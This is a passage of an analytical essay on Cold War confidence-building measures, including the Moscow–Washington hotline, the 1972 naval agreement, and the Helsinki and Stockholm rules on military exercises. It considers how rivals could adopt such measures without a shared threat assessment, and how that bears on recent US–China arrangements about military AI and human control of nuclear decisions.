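# Cold War confidence-building measures that required no shared threat assessment, and their use for AI

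## The danger of unintended war and the idea of confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is an arrangement between governments that makes military behaviour more predictable, or communication more reliable, without limiting anyone's weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted several during the Cold War, including a direct communications link between Moscow and Washington (1963), an agreement on how warships and aircraft behave near each other (1972), and a pair of permanently staffed offices that exchange notices of missile tests and similar events (1987).

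The two governments reached these agreements without settling what each wanted from the other or what was most likely to start a war between them. A threat assessment is a government's judgement of what the danger is, how likely it is, what causes it and what the rival intends, and Washington's and Moscow's assessments continued to differ. Since 2024 the United States and China have turned to similar measures for artificial intelligence, again without publishing a common view of the danger.

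### How a war could start without a decision to fight one

The Soviet Union had a basic nuclear arsenal by about 1960. From then on, according to *The Nuclear Seduction*, a book on the arms race, neither superpower had a usable superiority, because a nuclear war would probably have devastated both societies whatever the balance of weapons. Each side relied on deterrence, trying to prevent an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer ruinous retaliation. The strategist Bernard Brodie had argued early on that the chief purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, would now be to avert them.

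Deterrence works on leaders who weigh the consequences before deciding whether to go to war. It protects much less against unintended wars, which start through accident, misreading or unauthorised action rather than a considered decision. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis uses a related term, "inadvertent", for wars that states could have avoided without sacrificing their core values.

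An unintended war could begin with a technical accident or a false alarm. The introduction to a magazine reprint of Schelling's 1960 essay *Meteors, Mischief, and War* listed accidental, pre-emptive and false-alarm attacks, and attacks triggered by mischief, among the "very real dangers" of the time. The armed services replied that their precautions would keep pace with the technology. Goldstein and Miller doubted this in *Accidental War*, arguing that no control system can anticipate every form of aberrant behaviour.

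A military exercise could also start an unintended war, because an army gathering for manoeuvres looks, from across the border, much like one gathering to attack. Or a subordinate might act without orders. Jervis recounts that during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. Finally, a small clash, say between two ships, might spread, since nobody can be sure where the violence will stop once shooting starts.

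Leaders sometimes exploited that last uncertainty. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote of "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government presses its rival by starting something that neither of them fully controls. The line between intended and unintended war is therefore blurrier than the definition suggests, because a government may well have deliberately taken the risk that led to a war nobody chose.

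All these events are dangerous because each side fears being hit first, which Schelling called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Suppose both governments prefer peace, but whoever strikes first in a war does better than whoever strikes second. A government that becomes convinced war is coming then has a reason to attack, because it no longer sees peace as the alternative. Its rival sees it preparing, grows more afraid and prepares too.

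Early theorists, Jervis notes, concentrated on two variables, the advantage of striking first and the perceived likelihood of war, and neglected how much each state values a world that stays at peace. A small calculation (not Jervis's own) fits the three together. Call the value of continued peace V, the value of striking first F and the value of being struck first S, with V greater than F and F greater than S. Let p be the probability, in the government's own estimate, that the rival will attack if it waits. Waiting is then worth (1 − p)V + pS on average, and attacking is the better bet only when

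p > (V − F) / (V − S).

Suppose, for illustration, that a government values peace at 0, striking first at −80 and being struck first at −100. It attacks only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 80 per cent. If new weapons make a first strike more effective, so that striking first is worth −40, the threshold drops to 40 per cent. No leader does this calculation in a crisis, but it shows how different remedies work. Limits on weapons can raise the threshold. A telephone line or advance notice of an exercise doesn't change the threshold, but it can keep a false alarm or an unexplained troop movement from raising the government's estimate of the chance of attack.

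The early literature did little to establish how large the danger of unintended war was compared with other dangers. Jervis points out that the obvious historical example, the outbreak of the First World War, is ambiguous and fiercely disputed. Many strategists drew their lesson from the 1930s, when British conciliation failed to prevent war. Someone who thinks that aggressive states cause wars will worry more about looking weak than about false alarms. But as Jervis grants, even a highly aggressive rival can stumble into a war it does not want, so people who consider unintended war the lesser danger can still want to reduce it.

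### Cooperation between enemies

In the late 1950s, most Americans who worked on the subject treated military strategy and disarmament as separate, if not opposed. The Eisenhower administration's talks on ending nuclear tests and on preventing surprise attack both failed. The United States and the Soviet Union also proposed plans for general and complete disarmament, but each put the steps in an order the other was bound to dislike, as Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019). Talk of shared interests with the Soviets risked sounding soft on Communism.

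A group of scholars met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1960 to look for another approach. Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin drew the results together in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They began by observing that America's military relation with its potential enemies was "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides could gain by avoiding a war that neither wanted, lowering the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting any war that came. They listed avoiding false alarms and misunderstandings among the practical uses of collaboration.

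Schelling made the same point in terms of game theory in the abstract of *The Future of Arms Control*, where he called military preparations, and even war itself, "nonzero-sum". In a zero-sum game such as chess, whatever one player wins the other loses. In a nuclear war both sides could lose, so there are outcomes that both prefer to fighting, and enemies can look for them together.

Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could bargain over something, but Schelling and Halperin saw a common interest in military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. This claim was bolder then than it sounds now. It implied that a measure against false alarms was part of a sound military strategy, not a concession to the other side, and that generals could support it for their own reasons. Schelling and Halperin expected the idea to be hard to accept. "Military collaboration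 with potential enemies is not a concept that comes naturally", they wrote.

*The emergence of cooperation*, a study of how the idea spread, credits an American community of experts with a key role in creating an international understanding of nuclear arms control. Nobody had experienced a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers, so leaders' expectations depended on the experts' theories and models. The two sides may therefore have come to share some concepts even where their views of each other differed.

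Schelling and Halperin used "arms control" for this whole field, including tacit understandings and steps that one side takes alone. A narrower sense is more useful for telling measures apart. In that sense, arms control limits weapons, as a treaty capping the number of missiles does. Verification checks whether a party is complying, for instance by counting missiles from satellites or sending inspectors. A government takes a confidence-building measure when it tells the other side in advance about a missile test, which it can do without giving up any missiles or accepting inspections. The terms have never been used consistently, however. In 1986 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Accord at Stockholm* described a set of rules on military exercises as the first arms control agreement since SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, although the rules removed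 no weapons.

### The name, and the rules on exercises

The hotline and the naval agreement were already working when diplomats began calling such steps "confidence-building measures". On 1 August 1975, in Helsinki, the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania, 35 countries in all, signed the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975). Its "Document on confidence-building measures" refers to the dangers of "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities", particularly where states "lack clear and timely information" about them. The signatories' main remedy for misread exercises was notice. A state planning a large manoeuvre would tell all the others its purpose, the forces taking part, the area and the expected dates.

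The commitment was political and had no legal force, and the text describes it as voluntary. Inviting observers was also voluntary. The Soviet Union had to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European borders, which excluded most of its territory.

Negotiators met again in Stockholm in January 1984 to write something stricter. They spent most of the first eighteen months arguing about what a confidence-building measure should be, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986). The Soviet Union and its allies favoured a largely declaratory approach, while the NATO countries wanted concrete duties to inform, invite and admit inspectors. A substantial result looked achievable only in late summer 1986, when Moscow signalled that it would accept inspection on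 its own soil. The last dispute was over how large an exercise had to be to trigger the rules. NATO accepted higher figures than it had sought, and the Soviet side lowered its own slightly. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Europe Security Pact Approved* that NATO's military advisers did not think the compromise would materially affect how the agreement worked.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
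|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 3,000 troops for a sea landing or parachute assault |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Observers | At the host's choice | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops; from 5,000 for a landing or parachute assault |
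| Yearly calendar of exercises | None | Due by 15 November for the following year |
| Very large exercises | No special rule | Above 40,000 troops, only if in the yearly calendar; above 75,000, only if announced two years ahead |
| Inspection | None | On request, with no right of refusal within a yearly quota |

Under the inspection rules, a state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and demand to inspect it. The receiving state had to answer within 24 hours and let the team in within 36 hours of the request, and it could not delay the inspection by disputing the reasons for it. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. A state did not have to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one a year from the same country, and could keep inspectors out of sensitive installations.

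There was also an exception for exercises that commanders called without warning the troops involved. The state had to give notice of such an exercise only when it began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours.

The Stockholm rules combined confidence-building measures, in the form of notices and calendars, with inspections to verify them, which the definitions treat separately. The ceilings on unannounced exercises went a little further, since they restricted what an army could do, though not what it could own. Together the rules gave neighbours a baseline for judging large troop movements. A large force was probably on exercise if its state had listed the exercise on the calendar, given notice and admitted observers. If the state had done none of this, the force was a warning sign, and any of the other states could send a team to investigate.

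### Four kinds of measure

The Helsinki and Stockholm measures used routine notices, which are messages in an agreed form about events the sender has planned. The nuclear risk reduction centres of 1987 exchange similar messages between two capitals. A hotline carries whatever the governments choose to send, and they are not obliged to send anything. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020) distinguishes the hotline from the centres by user and content: heads of government use the hotline, while the centres exchange the information and notifications that other agreements require.

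A code of conduct works earlier, and lower down the chain of command. It tells a ship's captain or a pilot how to behave near the other side's forces, so that there is less to explain afterwards. The model is the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972. FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements* describes its purpose as reducing the possibility of conflict by accident, miscalculation or the failure of communication.

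A declared restraint is a government's public statement that it will not do something, such as hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to an AI system. This is the closest of the four to the declaratory approach the Soviet bloc favoured at Stockholm. It makes behaviour more predictable only so far as the other side believes it, and a declaration alone gives the other side no way to check.

### Dates, 1963–2026

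- **20 June 1963:** The United States and the Soviet Union agree to set up the hotline, which starts work in August.
- **30 September 1971:** They agree to add satellite circuits to it.
- **May 1972:** They sign the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit.
- **1 August 1975:** Thirty-five states conclude the Helsinki Final Act.
- **22 September 1986:** The same 35 states adopt the Stockholm rules, in force from 1 January 1987.
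- **September 1987:** Washington and Moscow agree to create the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which open in 1988.
- **January 1998:** The US and Chinese defence ministries agree to consult on military safety at sea, as FAS records.
- **April 1998:** The United States and China agree on a hotline between their governments, which the Arms Control Association dates as active from June.
- **November 2024:** Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirm that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
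- **September 2026:** After a summit in Washington, the United States and China agree to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agree to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.
- **19 November 2026:** The United States, China and Russia reaffirm that nuclear war "must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no time frame, as reported by Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.
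- **20 November 2026:** US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi have agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The account is in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

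## What the rivals had to agree on and what they could leave in dispute

Two governments can agree on one part of a threat assessment and disagree on the rest. In the early 1980s, among the worst years of the late Cold War, Washington and Moscow disagreed about each other's intentions, what might cause a war and how likely one was. They came closest to agreeing on how much damage a war would do.

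### Intentions, causes, likelihood and damage

In October 1980 Soviet analysts told the chief of military intelligence that the United States and NATO were trying to tip the military balance. A new American nuclear strategy signed by President Jimmy Carter looked to them like preparation for "a sudden preemptive strike". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, includes their document in its evidence. President Ronald Reagan found such fears baffling. "What the [hell] have they got that anyone would want?" he wrote in his diary in November 1983.

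Soviet officials did not share a single view of American intentions either. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later the Soviet leader, told the East German security chief that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to get their way without fighting. Simon Miles quotes the conversation from East German files in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020).

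The two sides disagreed about causes, and each could see a danger in what the other had built as a precaution. NATO presented the Pershing II missiles it began deploying in West Germany in late 1983 as an answer to Soviet SS-20s. Soviet leaders apparently saw them as a step towards a first strike that would cut warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. The two sides also disagreed about the missile's range. The advisory board puts it at 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites, while Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500.

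American officials disagreed about how likely Soviet leaders thought war was. Two American intelligence estimates, from May and August 1984, dismissed Soviet leaders' talk of war as propaganda and concluded that the leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". In 1990 the advisory board decided that those leaders had probably believed the chances of an American first strike were growing. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, had taken a middle position in January 1984. He thought the Soviet leadership was not especially nervous about an immediate clash, but very nervous about a decisive shift in the military balance five to ten years ahead.

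The rivals disagreed much less about the damage a nuclear war would do. Policymakers around the world, Miles writes, knew that it would bring only disaster. But according to Soviet military writings, the side that struck first would have an overwhelming advantage. American simulations suggested that Soviet forces caught by surprise could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war aims required. A Soviet planner therefore had a particular reason to fear striking second, even if he agreed with his American counterpart that any nuclear war would be a catastrophe.

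### The war scare of 1981–83

In 1981 the KGB began ordering its stations abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The advisory board also describes a KGB computer model, VRYAN (the V stands for "surprise"), which reportedly used 40,000 military, political and economic elements to compare Soviet and American power. American power was fixed at 100. The model's designers considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and comfortable at 70, and treated 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the model's score for Soviet power was 45. The Politburo reportedly received the results every month, though the board could not say how much they influenced its thinking.

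Western governments learned much of what they knew about RYAN from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He said that he never believed in the threat. His station ignored Moscow's demands until it realized Moscow was serious. Intelligence officers who are asked for signs of an attack are likely to report some, and the station then sent reports that he later thought might have fed the alarm.

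In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned that Soviet commanders had ordered fighter-bomber regiments in East Germany to arm one squadron each and hold it at thirty minutes' readiness. If the order applied to every regiment there, it covered at least 108 aircraft. Perroots advised his commander to watch and not to raise the American alert.

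A month later Perroots saw a further report that the alert in Poland had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In his 1989 memorandum, reprinted in an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's documentary history of the period, he wrote that he was "uncertain what advice [he] would have given" if he had known everything at the time. His remark suggests that knowing more about a rival's fears is not always safer, because a better-informed officer might have answered the Soviet alert with one of his own.

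Historians disagree about how frightened Moscow was. The May 1984 estimate argued that the Soviet command did not expect an attack, because it had alerted only selected air units. The advisory board thought the analysts were explaining away inconvenient facts. Miles sides largely with the analysts. He found that RYAN was still little more than a research and development project in 1983, that no document ties it to Able Archer, and that the story of a near-war rests on successive versions of Gordievsky's recollections. Soviet officials' memoirs dwell on the shooting down of a Korean airliner that autumn but don't mention the exercise. The State Department's history concludes that the reason for the alert "remains unclear".

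There is good documentation of the alert but not of the Politburo's beliefs. Even if Miles is right that nobody came close to war, U.S. officials did not know what Soviet leaders thought the danger was, and U.S. agencies were still arguing about it seven years later.

The United States agreed to new confidence-building measures while its own officials still disagreed about whether the Soviets really feared an American first strike. When Washington adopted the Stockholm rules on exercises in September 1986 and agreed to the risk reduction centres a year later, its last formal estimate on the question was that this fear was propaganda. The intelligence community did not put a revised view into a national estimate until February 1988, and then only in an annex. Lower-level analyses had shifted back and forth in the meantime, and Reagan recalled in his memoirs that by late 1983 he had begun to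 realise that many Soviet officials did fear a first strike.

### Geneva, 1958

A quarter of a century earlier, the two alliances had tried to start from the danger itself. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed on how to detect nuclear tests. Washington and Moscow then arranged a second expert meeting, on preventing surprise attack. In *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles*, written that July, President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, warned the secretary of state that the new problem was "wholly different in kind and in magnitude" from monitoring tests, and that the experts could not treat it in such specific technical terms.

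An American study group reached a similar conclusion in August. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), whose members included the chemist George Kistiakowsky and the Air Force general Curtis LeMay, found that observation alone would protect very poorly against a massive surprise attack, especially one by missiles, which left too little warning time for inspectors to help much. Effective safeguards would need limits on the forces themselves, and talks that avoided such limits were unlikely to get far. The group saw more value in observation as a guard against accidental war. If a missile launched by mistake exploded, a government that knew more about the other side's forces would be less likely to retaliate at once with everything it had.

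The Joint Chiefs of Staff nevertheless wanted the delegation to discuss only inspection. *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* (Minshull, 1958) set out the arguments that officers were making in private. They argued that limits on particular types of weapon would hurt the United States more, because it relied on a few types to deter a more varied Soviet force. They also distrusted the promise that the talks would be merely technical. They had heard the same about the nuclear test experts, whose success, they believed, had combined with world opinion and Soviet propaganda to push the United States into halting tests before any inspection system existed. On this view, a joint finding about the danger was risky because it would create pressure to act.

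The State Department thought talks without arms limits would be pointless. According to its *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, officials eventually discussed a compromise in which the delegation could study the effect of arms limits while preparing, but should ask Washington before discussing them in Geneva.

The conference opened on 10 November with five delegations from each alliance. That day Moscow radio, in a broadcast the CIA transcribed, called it "useless" to consider surprise attack without steps towards disarmament. Soviet proposals in this field had included limits on bomber flights, the closing of American bases abroad and a nuclear-free zone in central Europe. The Soviet government saw the danger in where Western forces were and what they were doing. The American delegation had come to discuss how each side could observe the other's preparations.

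The delegates never agreed on an agenda. The Soviet side refused to discuss long-range missiles and offered inspection in a zone reaching 800 kilometres on either side of the line dividing Europe. The chief American delegate, William Foster, considered this zone obviously inadequate. Soviet experts maintained that a major surprise attack would require an army to concentrate its ground forces first. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials* records that two retired generals who heard Foster's account in January 1959 doubted that Soviet policymakers believed this, and suspected an excuse for keeping inspectors away from missiles. After five weeks of discussions with Soviet experts, the Americans still could not tell what Moscow thought the danger was.

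The conference broke up on 18 December. The chief Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, told reporters that the West had turned it "into a means of preparing a surprise attack" by trying to place control posts on Soviet soil, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva*. The Soviet government still asked for the talks to resume on 15 January, in a note that Sobolev passed to the United Nations (*Question of Measures to Prevent Surprise Attack*, 1959). The Western governments did not agree, and the conference never reconvened. Foster reported a consensus among the participants that continuing under such narrow instructions would be useless. By May 1959 the West had moved its inspection proposals into a comprehensive peace plan for Europe, as a minister told the UK Parliament. A practical step against surprise attack now had to wait for agreement on nearly everything else.

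Joint study of a danger could still work. The nuclear test experts had managed it that same summer on a narrower question, although new American data soon undermined some of their figures. Foster thought the surprise-attack talks had been worth holding, since they exposed Soviet thinking and taught the Western delegations a good deal about inspection. But mutual inspection would have required both sides to give up valuable secrecy. Foster remarked that keeping its missile bases secret did as much for the Soviet Union as hardening them against attack would have done. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, Kistiakowsky, who also went to Geneva, told Eisenhower that inspection would reveal the deployments and readiness of American striking forces, and that the Soviets would gain a great advantage if it then failed to give warning. So the two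 governments might well have rejected mutual inspection in 1958 even if they had agreed completely about the danger.

### When a measure is worth accepting

A simple condition separates a government's reasons for accepting a measure from its need to agree with its rival. Call the governments A and B, and let i stand for either. Government i gains from a measure when

pᵢ × rᵢ × Lᵢ + bᵢ > cᵢ + mᵢ.

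Here p is the government's own estimate of the chance of a clash, r is the share of that risk it expects the measure to remove, and L is the loss it would suffer in a clash. Any other benefits, such as intelligence or goodwill, are included in b. The term c is what the government gives up, including money, secrets and freedom of action, and m is the harm if the measure makes the rival's unwelcome activity safer and so more frequent. Every term is specific to one government, so the two governments' estimates, pA and pB, need not be equal, and neither government needs to know the other's.

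Suppose two governments, A and B, both expect a measure to remove 10 per cent of the risk of a clash, and both put the loss from a clash at 1,000 in some arbitrary unit. For now, b and m are zero. A thinks the chance of a clash is 2 per cent, and B thinks it is 0.2 per cent. The measure is then worth 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2 to A and 0.2 to B.

| | A (estimate 2%) | B (estimate 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|
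| Benefit from lower risk | 2 | 0.2 |
| Cost 0.1 | Accepts, net gain 1.9 | Accepts, net gain 0.1 |
| Cost 1 | Accepts, net gain 1 | Refuses, net loss 0.8 |
| Cost 0.1 and harm 0.3 | Accepts, net gain 1.6 | Refuses, net loss 0.2 |

Rearranging the condition gives the lowest estimate at which a government will accept:

p > (c + m − b) / (r × L).

At a cost of 0.1, that threshold is 0.1 per cent, and both governments' estimates are above it. At a cost of 1, it is 1 per cent, and the same disagreement prevents a deal because the threshold falls between their estimates. Where the threshold falls matters more than how far apart the estimates are. Low-cost measures have low thresholds, so both governments can accept them even when their estimates differ widely.

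These measures can't survive every disagreement about the threat. If B put the chance of a clash at 0.01 per cent, the measure would be worth 0.01 to it, and even a cost of 0.1 would be too much. As p approaches zero, the risk term disappears, and B accepts only if b exceeds c + m. A government that sees no danger may still sign for prestige, better relations or a look at the other side's forces, but once those benefits are gone, it has no safety reason to keep using the arrangement.

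The other parts of a threat assessment affect the decision less directly. Beliefs about causes affect r. A government that blames its rival's bases for the danger will expect a telephone line to remove little of it. Beliefs about intentions affect c and m. A government that thinks its rival is hostile will expect it to exploit any secrets it learns, and will worry that it may treat a safety rule as permission to come closer. Chinese officials have made this last objection to rules for American patrols near their coast. In the table, a harm of 0.3 is enough to make B refuse a measure with almost no other drawback.

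The advisory board applied similar logic in its advice to American intelligence analysts. It wanted them to weigh each explanation of Soviet behaviour by both its probability and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. The board believed it would have been a mistake in 1984 to think that Soviet fear was probably propaganda, although an analyst could reasonably have thought so. Its main complaint, however, was that nobody had asked what would follow if the fear were real. In that case, a provocative exercise could start a war, so a modest precaution was worth taking even if analysts thought the fear was unlikely to be real.

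The condition is limited because it treats a government as having a single view, whereas in 1958 the Joint Chiefs and the State Department would have filled in its terms very differently. Even when two governments would both gain from a measure, they can fail to agree on which version to adopt. The Stockholm negotiators had to agree on how many troops would trigger the rules, what a notice must contain and when it was due, but not on why an exercise might alarm anyone.

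### Agreeing on outcomes and rules

In 1982 the political scientist Arthur Stein explained why some of these agreements need so little policing. He distinguished dilemmas of common interests from dilemmas of common aversions. An arms race can be a dilemma of common interests, because both sides would rather limit their weapons than race, but each does best if it arms while the other holds back. An agreement therefore needs ways to detect and deter cheating. In a dilemma of common aversions, the parties want to avoid the same outcome and only have to coordinate their behaviour. Two ships meeting head-on will pass safely if both turn right or both turn left, and once there is a rule, neither captain gains by breaking it.

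The captains in Stein's example need to agree only that a collision would be bad. They can disagree about who or what is creating the danger. Setting up a hotline is largely the same kind of coordination problem, since the two sides mainly have to agree on equipment and procedures. Advance notice of military exercises fits less well. A state planning an attack has every reason to send a false notice or none, and the Stockholm negotiators added inspections. Real encounters at sea are also more complicated than Stein's example. A captain who wants to shadow a carrier, or to show that he won't give way, also wants to avoid a collision but would rather the other ship turned.

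The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described something similar in courts and called it an "incompletely theorized agreement". Judges often agree on a ruling, and on a modest reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper theory of law. Similarly, one person may support protecting an endangered species because it could be useful to people, and another because they think it has value of its own. Both can vote for the same law without giving up a principle or having to win the argument first.

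Such agreements are weakest in cases that nobody foresaw, where people go back to their reasons and find that the reasons differ. A court can settle the new case, but two rival governments have no court above them. Able Archer suggests what the price can be. The Helsinki rules of 1975 turned on the number of troops in a manoeuvre. The worrying part of Able Archer was a rehearsal of nuclear release procedures by headquarters staff, which a count of troops would not pick up. Governments that had compared their fears more openly might have chosen a different trigger. (They might also have ended up like the delegates of 1958, with no trigger at all.)

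### A shared fear and shared ideas

The superpowers arguably did share the part of the threat assessment that mattered, because there is good evidence that both feared nuclear war. In *Probable Soviet Positions at a Technical Conference* (1958), written before the Geneva conference, the CIA expected Moscow to seek greater security partly by making nuclear war less likely. In June 1983, months before Able Archer, Andropov told the former ambassador Averell Harriman that war "could happen through miscalculation", and called this the two countries' "common foe". According to Miles, the shared understanding that nuclear war meant disaster was a crucial force in preventing it.

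This objection is largely right, and the claim that no shared assessment was needed is too broad. Under the condition above, a government for which L is close to zero has no safety reason to accept any measure. Both sides had to regard some outcome as very bad, which is also Stein's minimum. Andropov's remark even suggests some agreement on causes, since he accepted that a war might begin by mistake.

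But the shared fear settled little. Both governments had it in 1958 and still could not agree on an agenda. In 1983 they could share it without agreeing on whether the Americans were planning a first strike, whether the Pershing II made one more likely, or whether Soviet alarm was sincere. It is also hard to say how strong the fear must be. Each superpower could destroy the other throughout the years in which they made these agreements, so their record can't show whether rivals with less to lose would have made them.

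Emanuel Adler argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that leaders took their expectations of nuclear war from expert theory. If he is right, a government could not fill in p, r or L by itself. It first needed the idea that an accidental war was possible and that enemies could jointly make one less likely, and it had to hope that its rival had the same idea. Agreements that seemed to need no shared view would then have depended on a shared theory that experts had already spread.

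The 1958 conference offers some support for this. Two days into the talks, *Stability* (McRae, Lowry and Harrison, 1958) proposed to the American delegation that inspection systems be judged by their effect on stability, a criterion that became central to later arms control. The working group had already defined stability as freedom from the threat of surprise attack, and had argued that it depended heavily on how vulnerable one's own retaliatory forces were. Soviet negotiators, meanwhile, were arguing about bases and disarmament. The measures that worked came later, when such ideas had had more time to spread.

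People can share a concept, however, without sharing an assessment. Two doctors can both know what a stroke is and disagree about whether a patient is having one. Adler's account also allows for a good deal of disagreement, since the American community was several factions that shared some views and opposed the same rivals. If the experts could cooperate without a single view of the danger, governments might too.

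Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower after Geneva that the Soviets had kept a high-powered group working on disarmament since the end of the Second World War, and that their delegates immediately saw the weak points in every American proposal. The Soviets understood the American ideas well enough, but disliked what those ideas implied for Soviet secrecy.

Adler's argument is probably strongest for limits on weapons, where each side must accept a theory of which weapons make war more likely. A rule about how close two ships may come requires much less agreement. The historian Yuan Zhang, in a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, argues from American records that even in the 1972 naval agreement, each government cared more about reducing incidents in ways that suited its own strategy and tactics than about solving a common problem. In Zhang's view, the agreement only changed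 the form of their confrontation and did not ease the tension between them.

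## The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, an urgent letter from the Soviet leader could take half a day to reach the American president. On 26 October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev offered President John F. Kennedy the outline of a settlement in which Soviet ships would carry no more arms to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. A messenger brought the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy's cabled translation, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), is dated 7 p.m. The White House received the letter that evening, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* puts the time for translation, transmission and delivery at more than eleven hours. If the translators had finished by 7 p.m., most of the delay was in getting the text from the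 embassy to Kennedy.

The next day the Soviet leadership sent a second letter adding a harder condition, the removal of American missiles from Turkey. It broadcast the letter on Soviet radio to avoid waiting for translation and the telegraph, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Kennedy gave his answer to the Soviet embassy and released it to the press, as the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962) records. On 28 October he replied to another broadcast before the official text had reached him, as he mentions in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962).

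Radio solved the problem of speed, but a leader who bargains by radio does so in front of his allies and his critics at home. Distrust was also a problem, and no equipment could solve it. Khrushchev had assured Kennedy that there would be no missiles in Cuba, and *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) argues that this deception had contaminated every existing channel between the two men.

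### From disarmament plan to separate agreement

Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, had already suggested to American officials in 1958 that they set up a direct line to Moscow. In 1960 Gorkin asked in an open letter whether a world must be lost "for want of a telephone call". *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a detailed technical history, says that soldiers and diplomats reportedly disliked the idea of a president talking to the Russians behind their backs.

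The proposal then became part of the talks on general and complete disarmament. In April 1962 the United States gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva an outline treaty that included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government. The Soviet draft of March 1962 had no such provision. In July Moscow added better communications between leaders, along with a ban on joint manoeuvres and an exchange of military missions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements* recounts that these measures were inseparable from the rest of the Soviet programme. Although both governments now wanted a line between their leaders, they could not have one until they agreed on general disarmament.

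After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States no longer tied the hotline proposal to a larger package. In a working paper of 12 December 1962, it listed several steps against accidental war and offered to take them "either as a group or separately". It gave one example of when leaders might use a special link, a military crisis that directly threatened one of them and moved too fast for ordinary consultation. It suggested that the two sides need not specify every case in advance. On 5 April 1963 the Soviet Union accepted the link without the other steps (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). The two delegations signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June.

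Miller attributes the change to the shock of the missile crisis, and the timing fits, though Soviet leaders' reasons are much less well documented than American ones. In terms of the previous section's condition, the crisis probably raised both governments' estimates of the chance of a clash, while separating the hotline from disarmament meant each had to give up much less. The Soviet Union would not have to admit inspectors to its missile bases, which Western experts had wanted in 1958.

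The Americans explained the hotline with two phrases that are not in the document the Soviet representative signed. Kennedy said on 10 June that a direct line could help each side avoid "misreadings of the other's actions" in a crisis. Ten days later the White House described the line as a first step against war "by accident or miscalculation" in its *Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (1963).

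### What the memorandum required and what it left out

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963; Federation of American Scientists copy) has three short paragraphs and a technical annex. Each government had to arrange the link on its own territory, keep it working continuously, and promptly deliver any message from the other head of government to its own. The annex specified the circuits, the equipment, the languages and who would pay for what.

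A leader who received a message had no duty to answer it. The link was "for use in time of emergency", but the agreement does not define an emergency or specify who decides that one exists. It also contains no promise of peaceful intentions and no account of what had gone wrong over Cuba or what might go wrong next.

These gaps made the memorandum easy to sign, because the negotiators did not have to discuss whether American bases or Soviet missiles were the real danger. The gaps also left each leader free to use the link to threaten or deceive the other, or to ignore it. American officials later had calls go unanswered on their own lines to Beijing. Moscow and Washington filled one gap in 1971, when an agreement on nuclear accidents named some occasions for using the hotline, such as giving notice of missile launches.

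### How a message travelled

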